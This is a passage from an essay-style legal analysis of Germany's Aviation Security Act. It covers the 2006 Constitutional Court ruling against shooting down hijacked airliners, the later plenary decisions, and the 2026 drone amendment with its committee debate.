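The Act set out a sequence of measures, and the armed forces could move to a harsher one only after the milder ones had failed.

| Measure | Section | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the aircraft, warn it, try to divert it | 15(1) | The air traffic control authority may ask for this |
| Force it off course, force it to land, threaten force, fire warning shots | 14(1) | A grave accident is imminent, and warning and diverting have failed |
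| Shoot at the aircraft | 14(3) | Someone evidently means to use it against human lives, and nothing else can avert the danger |

When several measures might work, the forces had to choose the one likely to do the least harm. The chief of staff of the air force had to tell the defence minister without delay about any situation that might lead to the use of force. Only the minister, or the cabinet member authorised to stand in if the minister was unavailable, could give the order under section 14(3). Unlike the Americans, the German drafters assumed that a politician would always be reachable.

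The government first had to decide whether to deploy the armed forces. If the danger affected only one federal state (Land), the defence minister decided at that state's request and in consultation with the interior minister. If it affected more than one, the cabinet decided in consultation with the states. If the cabinet could not decide in time, the defence minister decided instead, again in consultation with the interior minister. The drafters expected this to be the usual procedure.

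Section 14(3) did not mention passengers, and even its supporters disagreed about whether it applied to aircraft carrying them. The Greens, part of the governing coalition, said they had voted for it on the understanding that it did not permit killing anyone uninvolved in the crime. The government told the Court that the strict conditions ruled out firing on an aircraft with innocent people aboard, but also argued that such people had become part of the weapon. The judges looked at the memorandum accompanying the bill, which described the danger to people on board without distinguishing attackers from victims. At the hearing, most of the Bundestag's representatives accepted that the provision could, at least in theory, apply to an airliner full of passengers.

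Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain brought the case, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). One of the lawyers was Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice-president of the Bundestag. The judges heard the complaint because all six flew often and could not reasonably be expected to wait until they became victims of a shoot-down.

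### Why the federation lacked the power

The first ground of the judgment concerned the division of powers between the federation and the states. In Germany the police belong mainly to the states and the armed forces to the federation. Under Article 87a of the Basic Law, the German constitution, the federation may use the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it. The exception that came closest to covering a hijacked airliner was in Article 35, which allows the armed forces to help the states deal with a natural disaster or an "especially grave accident". Parliament had added those provisions in 1968, after soldiers helped Hamburg during the flood of 1962.

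The Court agreed with the government that a deliberate crash could count as an accident in this sense, and that the forces need not wait for the impact if disaster was nearly certain. But it held that soldiers who help the police are doing police work and may use only the kinds of weapon that the police have, which excluded the weapons of a fighter aircraft.

The Court also objected to the minister's role. When a danger crosses state borders, Article 35 gives the decision to the Federal Government, meaning the whole cabinet. An airliner would usually cross such a border, and the Act would then usually let one minister decide alone. The judges did not accept urgency as an excuse. They thought the shortage of time showed that such decisions could not, as a rule, be made in the way the constitution required. American officials, facing the same shortage of time, had instead moved the power further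 down the chain of command.

Some of the Act's defenders had tried to avoid Article 35 by calling a terrorist attack a matter of defence. In *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* (2006), the constitutional lawyer Oliver Lepsius reads the judgment as a refusal to stretch the idea of war in this way, and he welcomes it. The judges reasoned more narrowly that Parliament had drafted the relevant sections of the Act as help for the state police, so they could not also count as national defence.

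This ground was enough to void section 14(3), and Lepsius observes that the Court could have stopped there. Parliament could have overcome this objection by amending the constitution, and the Court later relaxed part of the objection itself. But the Court also held that the provision violated the passengers' dignity, and the Basic Law forbids any amendment that touches human dignity. Parliament therefore could not authorize shooting down an airliner with innocent people aboard, even by an ordinary constitutional amendment.

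### The dignity argument, premise by premise

The judges' reasoning on dignity breaks down into six steps:

1. Every human life has equal value. The state must not take it unlawfully and must protect it against others.
2. Parliament may limit the right to life by statute, but no statute may violate human dignity.
3. The state violates dignity if it treats a person as a mere object, in a way that fundamentally calls into question that person's standing as a subject with rights.
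4. The passengers and crew of a hijacked airliner cannot influence what happens to them, and they cannot escape the state's missile any more than they can escape the hijackers.
5. A state that shoots the airliner down will almost certainly kill them, and it does so as a means of saving others.
6. It therefore treats them as mere objects, and no statute may authorise it to do so.

Article 2 of the Basic Law protects life but permits limits on that right, which is how German law can allow a police marksman to kill a hostage-taker. Article 1, which protects dignity, permits no limits, so once a court finds a violation, no benefit to anyone else can justify it. Lepsius therefore calls dignity "a truly sharp weapon" and warns against using it lightly.

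The third step is the object formula, which the Court had used since the 1950s. In an earlier case, the judges had linked it to the principle that each person must always be an end in himself. That principle resembles Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, though the 2006 judgment does not mention Kant. The formula is hard to apply because the state routinely treats people as objects of its action, for example when it arrests or taxes them. The judges acknowledged that its meaning has to be worked out for each situation.

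Almost everything therefore depends on the fifth step. Helplessness alone does not make someone an object, since a surgeon can still treat an anaesthetised patient with respect. The English version of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) says that the passengers "are killed as a means to save others" and that the state decides "unilaterally" whether they will live. The first description is open to the obvious objection that the passengers' deaths do not help anyone. The second does not depend on their deaths being useful.

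Lepsius argues that the Court had quietly abandoned the close link between life and dignity drawn in its first abortion ruling, in 1975. The judgment gives this limited support, since it called life the "vital basis" of dignity and relied on the right to life and the guarantee of dignity together. He is more persuasive when he says that the decisive wrong was the loss of legal protection. A statute that plans for the passengers' deaths as unavoidable damage removes their legal protection before any aircraft takes off.

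### The Court's answers to five defences

The government had said that anyone who flies must be aware of the danger of hijacking, and some lawyers argued that passengers consent to a shoot-down when they board. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". A better version of the argument is that passengers would agree if asked, since any of them might one day be on the ground instead. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who defends the judgment in his book *Force and Freedom*, replies that even if consent would be sensible, nobody has given it. His passage appears in the discussion under Bertram (2011), *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners*, where another contributor argued that refusing to fire insults the passengers, because it assumes that they would let many others die for a few more minutes of life. Some passengers may be willing to do that, but the official who gives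 the order cannot know which.

A second defence of the Act was that the passengers would die anyway. The Court answered that the constitution protects every life equally, however short the time remaining. It added that nobody could usually be sure the passengers would die. The judges' summary of September 11 mentioned that passengers may have changed the fourth aircraft's course. Shooting down an aircraft just before a successful revolt would kill people who might have lived.

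The government also argued that people aboard a hijacked airliner are, "so to speak", part of the weapon, because nothing can separate them from it. The judges treated this as a denial that the victims were human beings, and said it reduced them to "part of a thing". This was a little unfair to the government, which was also pointing out that a missile cannot hit the aircraft and spare the people inside. But that only explains why the state cannot shoot down the aircraft without killing them, and gives no reason to think they have lost their right not to be killed.

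A fourth defence appealed to a duty to give up one's life if this is the only way to save the state from destruction. The Court left open whether such a duty could exist, because the Act dealt with police emergencies and not with attacks meant to destroy the legal order. The attacker might be an ordinary criminal or, as at Frankfurt, a confused individual. The judgment may therefore not protect passengers when an attack threatens the state itself. It matters which attacks count as such a threat, and the judges evidently did not think that a political motive was enough.

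The last argument for the law was that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The Court agreed that the state has this duty, but held that it generally has a wide choice of how to fulfil it and may use only constitutional means. The passengers are also entitled to protection, and a state that shoots them down attacks them instead of protecting them. Lepsius thought the case was an ideal chance to develop the duty to protect, which the interior minister, Otto Schily, had relied on. Lepsius took the Court's brief treatment of the duty as a sign that the idea was in decline.

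### What pilots and cabin crew told the Court

The dignity argument assumes that the minister has the facts right. Vereinigung Cockpit, the pilots' association, told the judges that this would rarely be the case. The crew is the best source of information, but it may be unable to report that it has lost control of the aircraft. Fighters cannot fly too close without creating a danger of their own, and even in ideal weather their pilots would learn little about what was happening on board. The hijackers' aims would probably remain guesswork until the end.

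The pilots concluded that a minister who waited for established facts would almost certainly act too late. To act in time, the minister would have to act on suspicion, so the system could work only if it overreacted from the start. UFO, the cabin crew's union, added that the minister would hear about the cabin at third hand, since attendants would report to the cockpit and the cockpit to the ground. The attendants might be speaking under threat, and the situation aboard could change within seconds.

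The judges found this convincing, partly because the Act required several authorities to take part before the minister could give the order. That would take time, and an airliner crosses Germany quickly. Lepsius estimated roughly 15 minutes for the alarm and another 15 for the fighters to reach the aircraft, while an airliner could cross the country within 60. He concluded that the minister would hardly ever have time to be found, briefed and ready to decide, and that the law was largely symbolic. His estimate suits an airliner that changes course without warning near a city, but the Frankfurt glider stayed in the air for about two hours, which would have left plenty of time.

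This evidence also counts against the American solution, since a general would know no more than a minister about what was happening in the cabin. Either could misinterpret a silent radio, because airliners lose contact with the ground quite often, as Lepsius pointed out.

It is harder to say how much the judgment depends on the evidence. Lepsius thinks the evidence did much to convince the judges, and he reads this part of the ruling as an unspoken finding that the law could not achieve its purpose. The wording suggests that it mattered less. In the German text, the Federal Constitutional Court called it inconceivable to kill innocent people under a statute, "gegebenenfalls sogar" (if need be, even) while accepting such uncertainties. The word "even" suggests that the uncertainty makes an existing wrong worse. The Court's newer English translation has "especially when such uncertainties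 exist", which gives the uncertainty slightly more weight. In the next lines, the judges said the only decisive point was that parliament may not authorise such killings and so make them lawful.

The ruling on dignity would therefore probably stand even if a minister knew exactly what was happening in the cockpit. Ripstein also reads it as a claim about what the state may decide, whatever the facts. Anyone who rejects the dignity argument can still use the pilots' evidence against the Act, but that evidence shows only that this procedure was too slow and too poorly informed. Parliament could try to fix those faults with better communications or a stricter standard of proof.

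### Aircraft with only attackers aboard, or nobody

The judges held that shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only people who meant to use it as a weapon, would not violate human dignity. Attackers also have dignity, but the state does not treat them as mere objects when it stops them, because it is holding them responsible for what they have chosen to do. Some people had cited the police marksman's shot in defence of the Act, but Kastler's summary of the case, *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen § 14 Abs. 3 des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, makes the same distinction there, since the marksman aims at the hostage-taker and not at the hostage.

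Since dignity did not settle this case, the judges could ask whether shooting down the plane was proportionate. They found that saving lives was a weighty enough aim, and that there were conceivable situations in which shooting would work and nothing milder would. The attackers could also save themselves at any moment by turning away, while the people below usually could not escape.

The judges also treated uncertainty differently in this case. If the suspicion is mistaken, the people in control of the aircraft can show this by changing course or landing after a warning shot, which hostages cannot do. The judges therefore held attackers responsible for any remaining doubt about their motives, but still required certainty that an attack was under way. They added that the state must also protect people whom falling wreckage might kill, and should consider them before each order.

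This reasoning fits a determined attacker well, but it is harder to apply to the incident that helped produce the Act. The Frankfurt pilot was alone and had threatened a building full of people, so he seems to fall within the exception. But he was too ill to stand trial, and the judges had based the exception on an attacker's "self-determined" conduct without discussing attackers who are not responsible for their actions. The state could still argue that it may defend people against a danger whether or not anyone is to blame for it, but the Court had relied on a different argument. The test of cooperation also fails for a pilot who has passed out, like the one in the business jet that crossed Washington in 2023, because his silence would not be evidence that he intended to attack.

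The federation had no power to pass section 14(3) of the Act, so the whole provision was void, even for aircraft with nobody on board. The milder measures, such as diverting an aircraft or firing warning shots, remained in force because the complainants had not challenged them.

### Whether the passengers are used as a means

The best-known objection is to the claim that the state kills the passengers "as a means". Several contributors to the discussion under Bertram's post pointed out that the passengers' deaths do nothing to save the people on the ground. Destroying the aircraft saves them, and would do so even if every seat were empty. Philosophers often distinguish between harm that a plan needs and harm that it merely causes, and the doctrine of double effect allows the second kind in some circumstances if the good achieved is great enough. On this view, the passengers' deaths are a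 terrible side effect, and the state does not use the passengers as a means.

I̶f the objection is right about the ordinary meaning of "means", part of the judges' wording has to go.

Ripstein answers by comparing the passengers to bystanders. He argues that if the state cannot order someone into the path of a bullet to protect another person, it cannot conscript the passengers into its rescue plan either. The comparison is not close, because the first plan needs the person's body to stop the bullet, whereas the state does not need passengers on the airliner and would prefer that there were none.

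The judges' second description is a better answer. Even if the deaths are useless to the plan, the state has unilaterally decided that these people will die for the benefit of others, and has written that decision into law. German criminal law also helps explain the Court's language. It treats a killing as intentional if the person responsible knows that death is certain to follow, even if they would rather avoid it. By that standard, a minister who orders a shoot-down kills the passengers intentionally, regardless of how a philosopher would describe the minister's aim.

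If the state may never knowingly kill innocent people as a side effect, it is hard to see why the law should accept some civilian deaths from attacks on military targets in war. The judges confined their ruling to "non-warlike" operations and did not explain why dignity, which allows no exceptions, should depend on that label. Hostage rescues are easier to reconcile with the ruling. Police who storm a building accept a risk that hostages will die, but they do not know that all of them will, and each hostage has a chance of survival that passengers do not have when a missile hits their airliner.

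### The people on the ground

A more practical objection is that the ruling abandons people on the ground. After the judgment, Clemens Binninger, a conservative member of the Bundestag, said that Germany might now have to watch an aircraft fly into a building, according to the Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*. He saw the result as a dilemma, although his own party had always said that the federation lacked the power to pass the law. Bertram considered the Court's position so implausible that it refuted the reasoning behind it.

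The usual reply is that killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing. The right not to be killed by the state requires the state not to fire, while the right to protection lets it choose among methods. The state can still evacuate buildings, as it did in Frankfurt, and use every measure short of destroying the aircraft. This reply is reasonable for a slow glider but much weaker for an airliner two minutes from a stadium, since the other measures may all have failed and the spectators will be unable to escape.

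Hörnle (2007), in *Hijacked Airplanes*, argues that the passengers' right not to be attacked does not automatically come first. On this account, a private person who shot the airliner down would commit a wrong that the law should excuse. State officials, however, owe protection to everyone, so the passengers' right conflicts with the right of the people on the ground to be protected. Hörnle argues that no theory of rights can settle such a conflict and that the state may therefore save the greater number.

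Hörnle's argument shows that a state which does nothing has also made a choice. But it works only if the right to be protected is roughly as strong as the right not to be killed, which the Court denied. If the state's duty to protect people could override the right not to be killed, it might also justify killing one healthy person to save several patients who need organs. Hörnle needs a way to rule that out. The obvious difference is that the passengers are about to die anyway, but this again raises the question of how anyone could know that.

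### Whether numbers may count

The complainants told the Court that the state may not kill people because they are fewer than those it hopes to save. The Bundestag was fairly open about making that comparison and described the Act as accepting a smaller number of deaths to avoid a larger one. The government insisted that it was not weighing lives against lives, which is hard to believe because the law was meant to reduce the number of dead. Before the case was decided, Beestermöller (2005) argued in *Ist im Krieg gegen Terrorismus alles erlaubt?* that the Act broke with an older understanding of basic rights on this point.

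Critics thought that the Court had lost sight of the stakes. On the day of the ruling, a commenter on Opinio Juris' *Germany Disarms Itself Against September 11 Attacks* (2006) said that the opinion "reads like a philosophy term paper" and asked whether it would make no difference if the target were a nuclear reactor. Under the judgment, the target would make no difference unless the attack amounted to war or threatened the existence of the state. Ripstein accepts this, saying that "the numbers cannot matter". Many people who share his respect for individual rights would still abandon the rule at some point if the alternative were tens of thousands of deaths. They would find it hard to say where that point lies, and a minister would have to set it in advance or decide it in minutes.

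The Court's claim concerned cases in which the state itself does the killing, so it did not need to hold that the number of lives saved never matters. A lifeboat crew that can reach only one of two sinking ships may surely go to the one with more people aboard, but it does not follow that the crew may sink the other ship to get there faster.

The number of people saved also matters less in the standard example than both sides often suppose. If everyone on the airliner will certainly die within minutes, shooting it down shortens their lives by those minutes but kills nobody who would otherwise have survived. Saving even one person on the ground might then seem enough to justify firing. This is the strongest case against the Court, and the judges' principle that a short life deserves the same protection as a long one seems very demanding when following it means letting a city block be destroyed.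 Their practical answer is more convincing. In a real emergency, the claim that the passengers are doomed would be a prediction by people who could not see into the cockpit and had every reason to hurry.

### What the Court left to the criminal law

The judges ruled that parliament may not make it lawful in advance to kill innocent passengers by shooting down a hijacked airliner. They expressly left open how the criminal law would treat a minister's order to do so anyway, or the act of carrying it out.

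German law separates justification, which makes an act lawful, from excuse, which leaves the act wrong but spares the person who committed it from punishment. The Bundestag had wanted section 14(3) to justify the actions of the minister and the soldiers. Without it, they might still be excused because they faced an impossible choice. Some lawyers think an official could even claim a justification under the general criminal law, but that would give the state, through the criminal code, a power that the constitution denies it.

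One contributor to the discussion under Bertram's post defended this arrangement. He argued that the law should not authorise the shoot-down, and that in an emergency someone should do what seemed right and then answer for it in court. An official who expects to face a judge will be slower to fire on weak evidence than one who has permission in advance. Lepsius similarly says that the Court denied parliament the right to make tragic choices, so that those who act cannot use a statute as their defence. *Shooting Down Hijacked Aeroplanes?*, an article in European Public Law, ends by questioning how far law can regulate emergencies.

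The arrangement is hard on the soldiers who would have to carry out a shoot-down order. The German Armed Forces Association had already criticized the Act because it gave soldiers no precise criteria and no reliable protection from prosecution or civil claims in foreign courts. A pilot would have to choose within moments between his duty to obey and his conscience. After the judgment, he would have to make the same choice without a statute authorizing the action, on the order of a minister who had no legal power to give it.

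## Germany after the judgment, 2007 to 2026

Germany's defence minister announced that he would order a hijacked airliner shot down, even though the Court had struck down the power to do so nineteen months earlier.

### Jung's announcement

In September 2007 Franz Josef Jung, the conservative defence minister, told the magazine Focus that he would have a hijacked airliner shot down if there was no other way to protect people on the ground. He relied on what German lawyers call a supra-legal emergency (*übergesetzlicher Notstand*), an unwritten defence for someone who breaks the law because every option would sacrifice lives. Lawyers developed it after the Second World War, when courts tried doctors who said they had handed some patients over to the Nazi killing programme to save the rest.

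Even lawyers who accept the defence usually treat it as an excuse that a court grants after the act, based on the facts of the case. Jung invoked it in advance, as if it gave him a power to act. The judges had just ruled that parliament could not create such a power by statute, so it is hard to see how a minister could have one without a statute.

His candour had some value. Voters and pilots have an interest in knowing whether a minister would give the order, and a hijacker who had read the judgment might otherwise have concluded that Germany would never fire. But he was also telling pilots to expect an order that the country's highest court had said no law could authorise.

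Thomas Wassmann, who chaired the association of German military jet crews, advised pilots not to obey an order to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Armed Forces Association, which represents soldiers, also objected. So did the Social Democrats, who were governing in coalition with Jung's party.

The coalition then tried to amend the constitution so that the armed forces could use military equipment in "particularly grave accidents". The attempt failed because it lacked a two-thirds majority, as Justice Reinhard Gaier later recalled in a dissent at the Federal Constitutional Court. Even if the amendment had passed, the ruling on the passengers' dignity would have stood.

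### A pilot who receives the order

The Soldiers Act limits German soldiers' duty to obey. A soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity, and must refuse one if carrying it out would be a crime. On the Court's reasoning, an order to destroy an airliner full of passengers violates dignity, and carrying it out would probably also be a crime, because no statute justifies the killing. A pilot who refused would therefore face little legal risk.

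A pilot who obeyed the minister's order could be charged with homicide. The order would protect him only if he had not realised that he was committing a crime and the circumstances had not made it obvious. A pilot who had trained since the judgment to intercept hijacked aircraft would find that difficult to argue.

The criminal code's excuse of necessity would not help the pilot much either, because it covers people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone else close to them, and he would be protecting strangers. He would have to hope that a court accepted the unwritten defence that Jung had claimed.

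In practice, this arrangement gives the fighter pilot a veto. In the United States, a general may have to decide because there is no time to reach the president. In Germany, even if a minister were on the line and ready to order the shot, the final decision would still fall to the pilot, who has the least time to think about it.

### The audience votes on "Terror"

"Terror", a play by the defence lawyer turned writer Ferdinand von Schirach, opened in Berlin and Frankfurt in October 2015. It depicts the trial of Major Lars Koch, a pilot who shot down a hijacked airliner with 164 people on board although his superiors had refused permission. The hijacker was steering it towards a stadium that held 70,000. The audience hears the evidence and then votes on whether Koch is guilty of murder.

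Most audiences acquitted him. In German theatres, about six in ten people voted "not guilty". On 17 October 2016, the broadcaster ARD showed a film version and asked viewers to vote by telephone or online. About 87 per cent of those who voted in Germany chose acquittal, as did 84 per cent in Switzerland, where the film aired the same evening.

The figures show that many people sympathise with a pilot in Koch's position, but they are weak evidence that the public wants a law permitting shoot-downs. The voters had bought a ticket or chosen to take part in a television event, so they do not represent the population. The gap between the theatre and television results also suggests that the setting and the way of voting affected the results.

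The ballot also had only two options. Thomas Fischer, then a presiding judge at Germany's highest criminal court, complained in Die Zeit that the play hid the distinction between a lawful act and one that is wrong but excusable. A viewer who thought Koch had done wrong but should not go to prison for it had to vote the same way as one who thought he had done right. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in Germany, which may have pushed some doubtful voters towards acquittal.

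Von Schirach also gave his audience more certainty than a real pilot would have, because the audience knows that there is a hijacker, what he intends and how many people are in the stadium. The play still leaves some doubts, as the prosecutor establishes that nobody tried to evacuate the stadium, although there was time, and that passengers may have been about to break into the cockpit. The pilots' association had raised similar doubts in the real case.

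### Military weapons in catastrophic cases

While Jung was making his emergency argument, a second challenge to the Aviation Security Act was still pending. Bavaria and Hesse had asked the Court's Second Senate to review the provisions on using the armed forces against aircraft. The Second Senate wanted to depart from parts of the 2006 ruling, which the First Senate had issued. The First Senate stood by its ruling, so the judges of both senates sat together as the Plenary to resolve the disagreement.

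The Plenary's decision of 3 July 2012 dealt only with the division of powers and the use of the armed forces. It did not change the ruling on dignity, and the power to shoot down an airliner remained void.

The Plenary gave up the 2006 rule that limited soldiers to police weapons in a disaster. The judges reasoned that the constitution allows the armed forces to "support" the police without specifying their equipment. Another article uses the same word about fighting armed insurgents, and everyone accepts that soldiers may use military weapons there. The constitution is also meant to allow an effective response to disasters, which the armed forces could not always provide with police weapons. Parliament had written the provision with floods in mind, but in the judges' view this did not stop later governments from applying it to other dangers.

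The Federal Constitutional Court then set narrow conditions:

- The event must be on a catastrophic scale. It is not enough that the police cannot cope, and danger from a demonstrating crowd does not qualify.
- The course of events leading to the catastrophe must already have begun, and severe harm must be likely to follow soon. The armed forces may not deploy as a precaution.
- Military force must be the last resort, both in whether the government uses it and in which weapons it chooses.

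The judges added that the armed forces have no general licence to protect German airspace. They may still help a pilot who is lost or ill, because this is technical assistance and involves no coercion. If they use threats or intimidation against an aircraft, they need the authority of a disaster deployment, even if they do not fire.

Gaier dissented on the use of weapons. He accused his colleagues of amending the constitution while claiming to interpret it, and of giving the government what it had failed to get from parliament. He cited the report of the parliamentary committee that drafted the emergency provisions in 1968, which said that the forces should deploy under arms only against insurgents carrying military weapons. The majority read that limit as applying only to uprisings. Gaier thought this implausible, because trade unions and others had strongly feared at the time that the government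 would use soldiers against strikers.

Gaier's other main argument concerned the time a cabinet needs to decide. He agreed with his colleagues that only the whole cabinet may deploy the armed forces in a disaster affecting more than one federal state. The delay matters less in a flood that develops over hours, but military weapons are typically needed when a disaster is minutes away, as with a hijacked airliner. He called a cabinet decision in such cases "simply dysfunctional". He inferred that the constitution's drafters had never meant to allow military weapons in disasters, since they would otherwise have given the decision to someone who could act quickly.

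This is a good objection to the majority's two rulings taken together. They allow the armed forces to use powerful weapons in an emergency, but the emergency may be over before the cabinet, which must authorize their use, has met. Gaier would have ruled the weapons out. A supporter of faster action could accept everything he said about the cabinet and conclude that parliament should amend the constitution to let one person decide.

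### A decision for the whole cabinet

The Plenary upheld the 2006 ruling that the defence minister could not decide alone in an emergency affecting several states, even if the cabinet had no time to meet. It added that the cabinet may not hand the decision to one of its members. The disaster article makes no exception for cases where there is no time for the normal procedure, unlike other articles of the constitution, which say who may act in such cases, for example when the police need to enter a home. The judges refused to create an exception, however urgent the danger.

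The Second Senate applied this ruling on 20 March 2013. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the judges struck down the minister's power to decide in urgent cases. They upheld the Act's milder measures, up to and including warning shots, and the simpler procedure for a danger confined to one federal state.

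Oliver Lepsius had judged the original law too slow for most cases even before the 2013 decision added more people to the procedure. If hijackers turn an airliner towards a city ten minutes away, at about 800 kilometres an hour, it is more than 130 kilometres from its target, and on many routes in Germany the danger will extend to more than one state. In that time, the National Air Security Centre has to recognise what is happening and alert the government. Someone then has to reach at least half the ministers, the minimum for a valid cabinet decision under the government's rules of procedure, and they have to hear the evidence and agree, perhaps by telephone.

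Fighters already nearby could check, warn or divert an aircraft without a cabinet decision, because air traffic control may ask the armed forces to do so. But the judges held that this authority ends once it is clear that someone means to use the aircraft as a weapon. From then on, the fighters' presence counts as a threat of force, and they may continue only under a deployment decision.

Even if the cabinet decided in time, it could not authorise the pilots to destroy the airliner. They could try to force it off course or fire warning shots, but they would have no lawful way to stop it if the hijackers ignored them. A minister who ordered them to shoot it down would be in the position Jung had described. The law is almost as strict for an aircraft carrying only attackers. The dignity ruling did not cover that case, and the Plenary had removed the general bar on military weapons, but parliament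 did not replace the void provision with one limited to such aircraft.

*Abwehr von Drohnen durch die Bundeswehr im Inland* (2025), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the cabinet procedure as a problem in urgent renegade cases. It also says that such deployments had remained constitutional theory because no government had ever tried one.

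The Court had reason to accept a slow procedure. The constitution's framers wanted it to be difficult to use soldiers inside Germany, and a rule that ministers could set aside in urgent cases would not restrain them much. The dignity ruling does not prevent Parliament from giving the decision to one minister, but doing so would require a constitutional amendment passed by a two-thirds majority.

### The drone amendment of 2026

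Parliament returned to the Act because of drones. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), the federal government's bill to amend it, cites a sharp rise in reports of illegal drones over critical infrastructure since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The government thought foreign states might be behind some of the drones because they were so capable. Under the existing Act the armed forces could force a drone down or fire a warning shot, but they could not shoot at it. The permitted measures are not much use against a drone because there may be nobody watching through its camera.

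The bill adds a section 15a, which lets the armed forces use weapons or other means, such as jammers, against unmanned aircraft to prevent a particularly grave accident. According to the government's explanatory notes, the circumstances must suggest an attack on human life or on a critical facility, and force must be the only way to stop it. Examples in the notes include a drone aimed at a large crowd, one carrying chemical or radioactive material, and an attack on a liquefied gas terminal. Because the 2006 judgment made an exception for unmanned aircraft, the bill needed no new argument about dignity.

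The bill also changes who decides. Previously, the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague standing in for him, had to decide on a danger within one state after consulting the interior minister. The bill gives that decision to the defence ministry rather than the minister personally, so officials can delegate it down the military chain of command. They only have to inform the interior ministry without delay. The federal government said the old procedure took too long for drones.

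This fits the 2013 ruling because the constitution does not say which federal body must decide in a disaster confined to one state, so parliament may let the ministry delegate the decision. The government mentions the head of the air force in its notes as a possible recipient. The bill does not change the procedure for disasters affecting several states, where the constitution names the Federal Government.

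| Danger | Who decides under the amended text | What the armed forces may do |
|---|---|---|
| The police need technical help | No deployment decision needed | Supply equipment for detecting and stopping drones, without using force themselves |
| Catastrophe threatens one federal state | Defence ministry or an officer it delegates to, at the state's request | Force aircraft down, threaten, fire warning shots; shoot at drones |
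| Catastrophe threatens several federal states | The whole cabinet | The same |
| A foreign state sends a military drone | The armed forces, as part of national defence | Shoot it down |

Germany has therefore adopted something close to the American solution, but only for unmanned aircraft and only within one state. The one-state limit could matter in an example from the government's own notes, in which attackers send drones against many places at once. If those places were in different states, the armed forces would probably need a cabinet decision, so the procedure would be slowest for the largest attacks.

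The armed forces need no such decision if the drone belongs to a foreign power's military, because repelling it is national defence. But somebody first has to establish who sent it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages point out that a foreign intelligence officer could launch a drone from a field in Brandenburg, where it would look much like a hobbyist's. They raise the idea of presuming, in doubtful cases, that the armed forces are responsible for dealing with the drone. That would save time, but it would also let soldiers use force within Germany because nobody knew who had sent the drone, which is roughly what the constitution's framers wanted to prevent.

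### What the experts told the committee

The Bundestag's interior committee heard six experts on 26 January 2026. According to the transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 22. Sitzung* (2026), most of them supported the aim of the bill, but they disagreed about whether the armed forces should have much of a role.

Simon Gauseweg, a lawyer at the European University Viadrina, welcomed in principle the power to shoot at drones but expected it to have almost no practical effect. He read the Court's decisions as requiring a danger comparable to a civil war or a military attack. An attack on a nuclear power station or a dam would qualify, but one on critical infrastructure in general would not. He called the armed forces' new role either symbolic politics or a worrying blurring of the line between police and military work.

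Gauseweg was less troubled by the delegation. He said the minister would remain in command and answerable, and nobody would leave such a decision to someone junior. A standing chain of command could respond at any hour without anyone waking the minister or fetching him from a meeting. He was more struck that the interior ministry would lose its say, since the police are the natural first source of help.

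Arnd Krummen of the police union GdP wanted to keep the consultation with the interior ministry, which the government wanted to drop to save time. He argued that drones over airports and public events are a matter for the police, and that a new joint centre for drone defence, which includes the armed forces, would save that time anyway. Heiko Stotz of the Armed Forces Association welcomed the shorter chain of command but warned that neither soldiers nor police had enough equipment across the country to stop drones in time.

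Gerald Wissel, who spoke for the commercial drone industry, said that observers on the ground cannot tell a toy from a drone delivering medicine or one about to attack, and that the bill did not make clear who would decide. Authorizing force faster would not solve this problem. Police already spend much effort on false reports, and Wissel expected about 10,000 commercial drone flights a day within ten years. Wrongly destroying a delivery drone does far less harm than wrongly destroying an airliner, though debris or a stray shot could still hurt someone. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages think this danger largely rules out shooting drones down over densely populated areas, where a crowd is most likely to need protection.

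The committee backed the bill without changes on 25 February. The conservatives, the Social Democrats and the far-right AfD voted for it, and the Greens and the Left voted against it for nearly opposite reasons. The Bundestag committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), records the Greens' complaint that the bill changed almost nothing and left each authority free to blame another. The Left thought the bill went beyond what the constitution allows. The Left also argued that shooting down a drone full of chemical or radioactive material was not a suitable way to avert the danger, which is a fair criticism of one of the government's examples.

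The committee also proposed a resolution asking the government to examine whether the operators of power stations, waterworks and similar sites should be able to detect and stop drones themselves. It reasoned that the authorities could not always respond in the extremely short time available. Allowing this would move the decision from the state to company staff. The AfD supported the idea but warned that private operators might make mistakes, work to different standards and face liability disputes.

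According to the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026), parliament passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026. The bill then went to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, with a deadline of 20 March. The Act takes effect the day after its promulgation, so the vote alone does not show that the armed forces have the new power.

### The attack at Leipzig airport

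The drone attack at Leipzig airport in August 2026 renewed the debate about who should stop drones over German airports. The Federal Police are normally responsible at a large airport, and the state police outside its fence, so a drone can move from one force's area to the other's within seconds. Manuel Ostermann of the police union DPolG had already argued at the January hearing that it makes no sense for the Federal Police to act only when a drone is over the apron. He wanted the law to give them a wider zone around each airport.

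Even with the amendment in force, soldiers could not fire at a drone merely because it was attacking an airport. Under the government's notes, attacks on aviation facilities count as possible catastrophes if they seriously disrupt transport and supplies, such as the movement of medical goods or troops. Gauseweg's stricter test would exclude many attacks that close a runway or damage an aircraft. An officer with delegated authority would have to choose between these two interpretations while the drone was in the air.

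Leipzig's airport is in Saxony, only a few kilometres from Saxony-Anhalt. The defence ministry could delegate the decision to an officer if the danger stayed within Saxony, but the whole cabinet would have to decide if it threatened both states.

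## Airliners shot down by mistake

As far as the public knows, no American general has used the delegated power against an aircraft, and Germany never fired on one under its Act, so neither country's record can show how often a commander able to order a shoot-down quickly would destroy the wrong aircraft. The closest evidence comes from cases in which air defence crews shot down airliners by mistake. An American cruiser did so in 1988, an Iranian missile unit in 2020 and Russian air defences in 2024.

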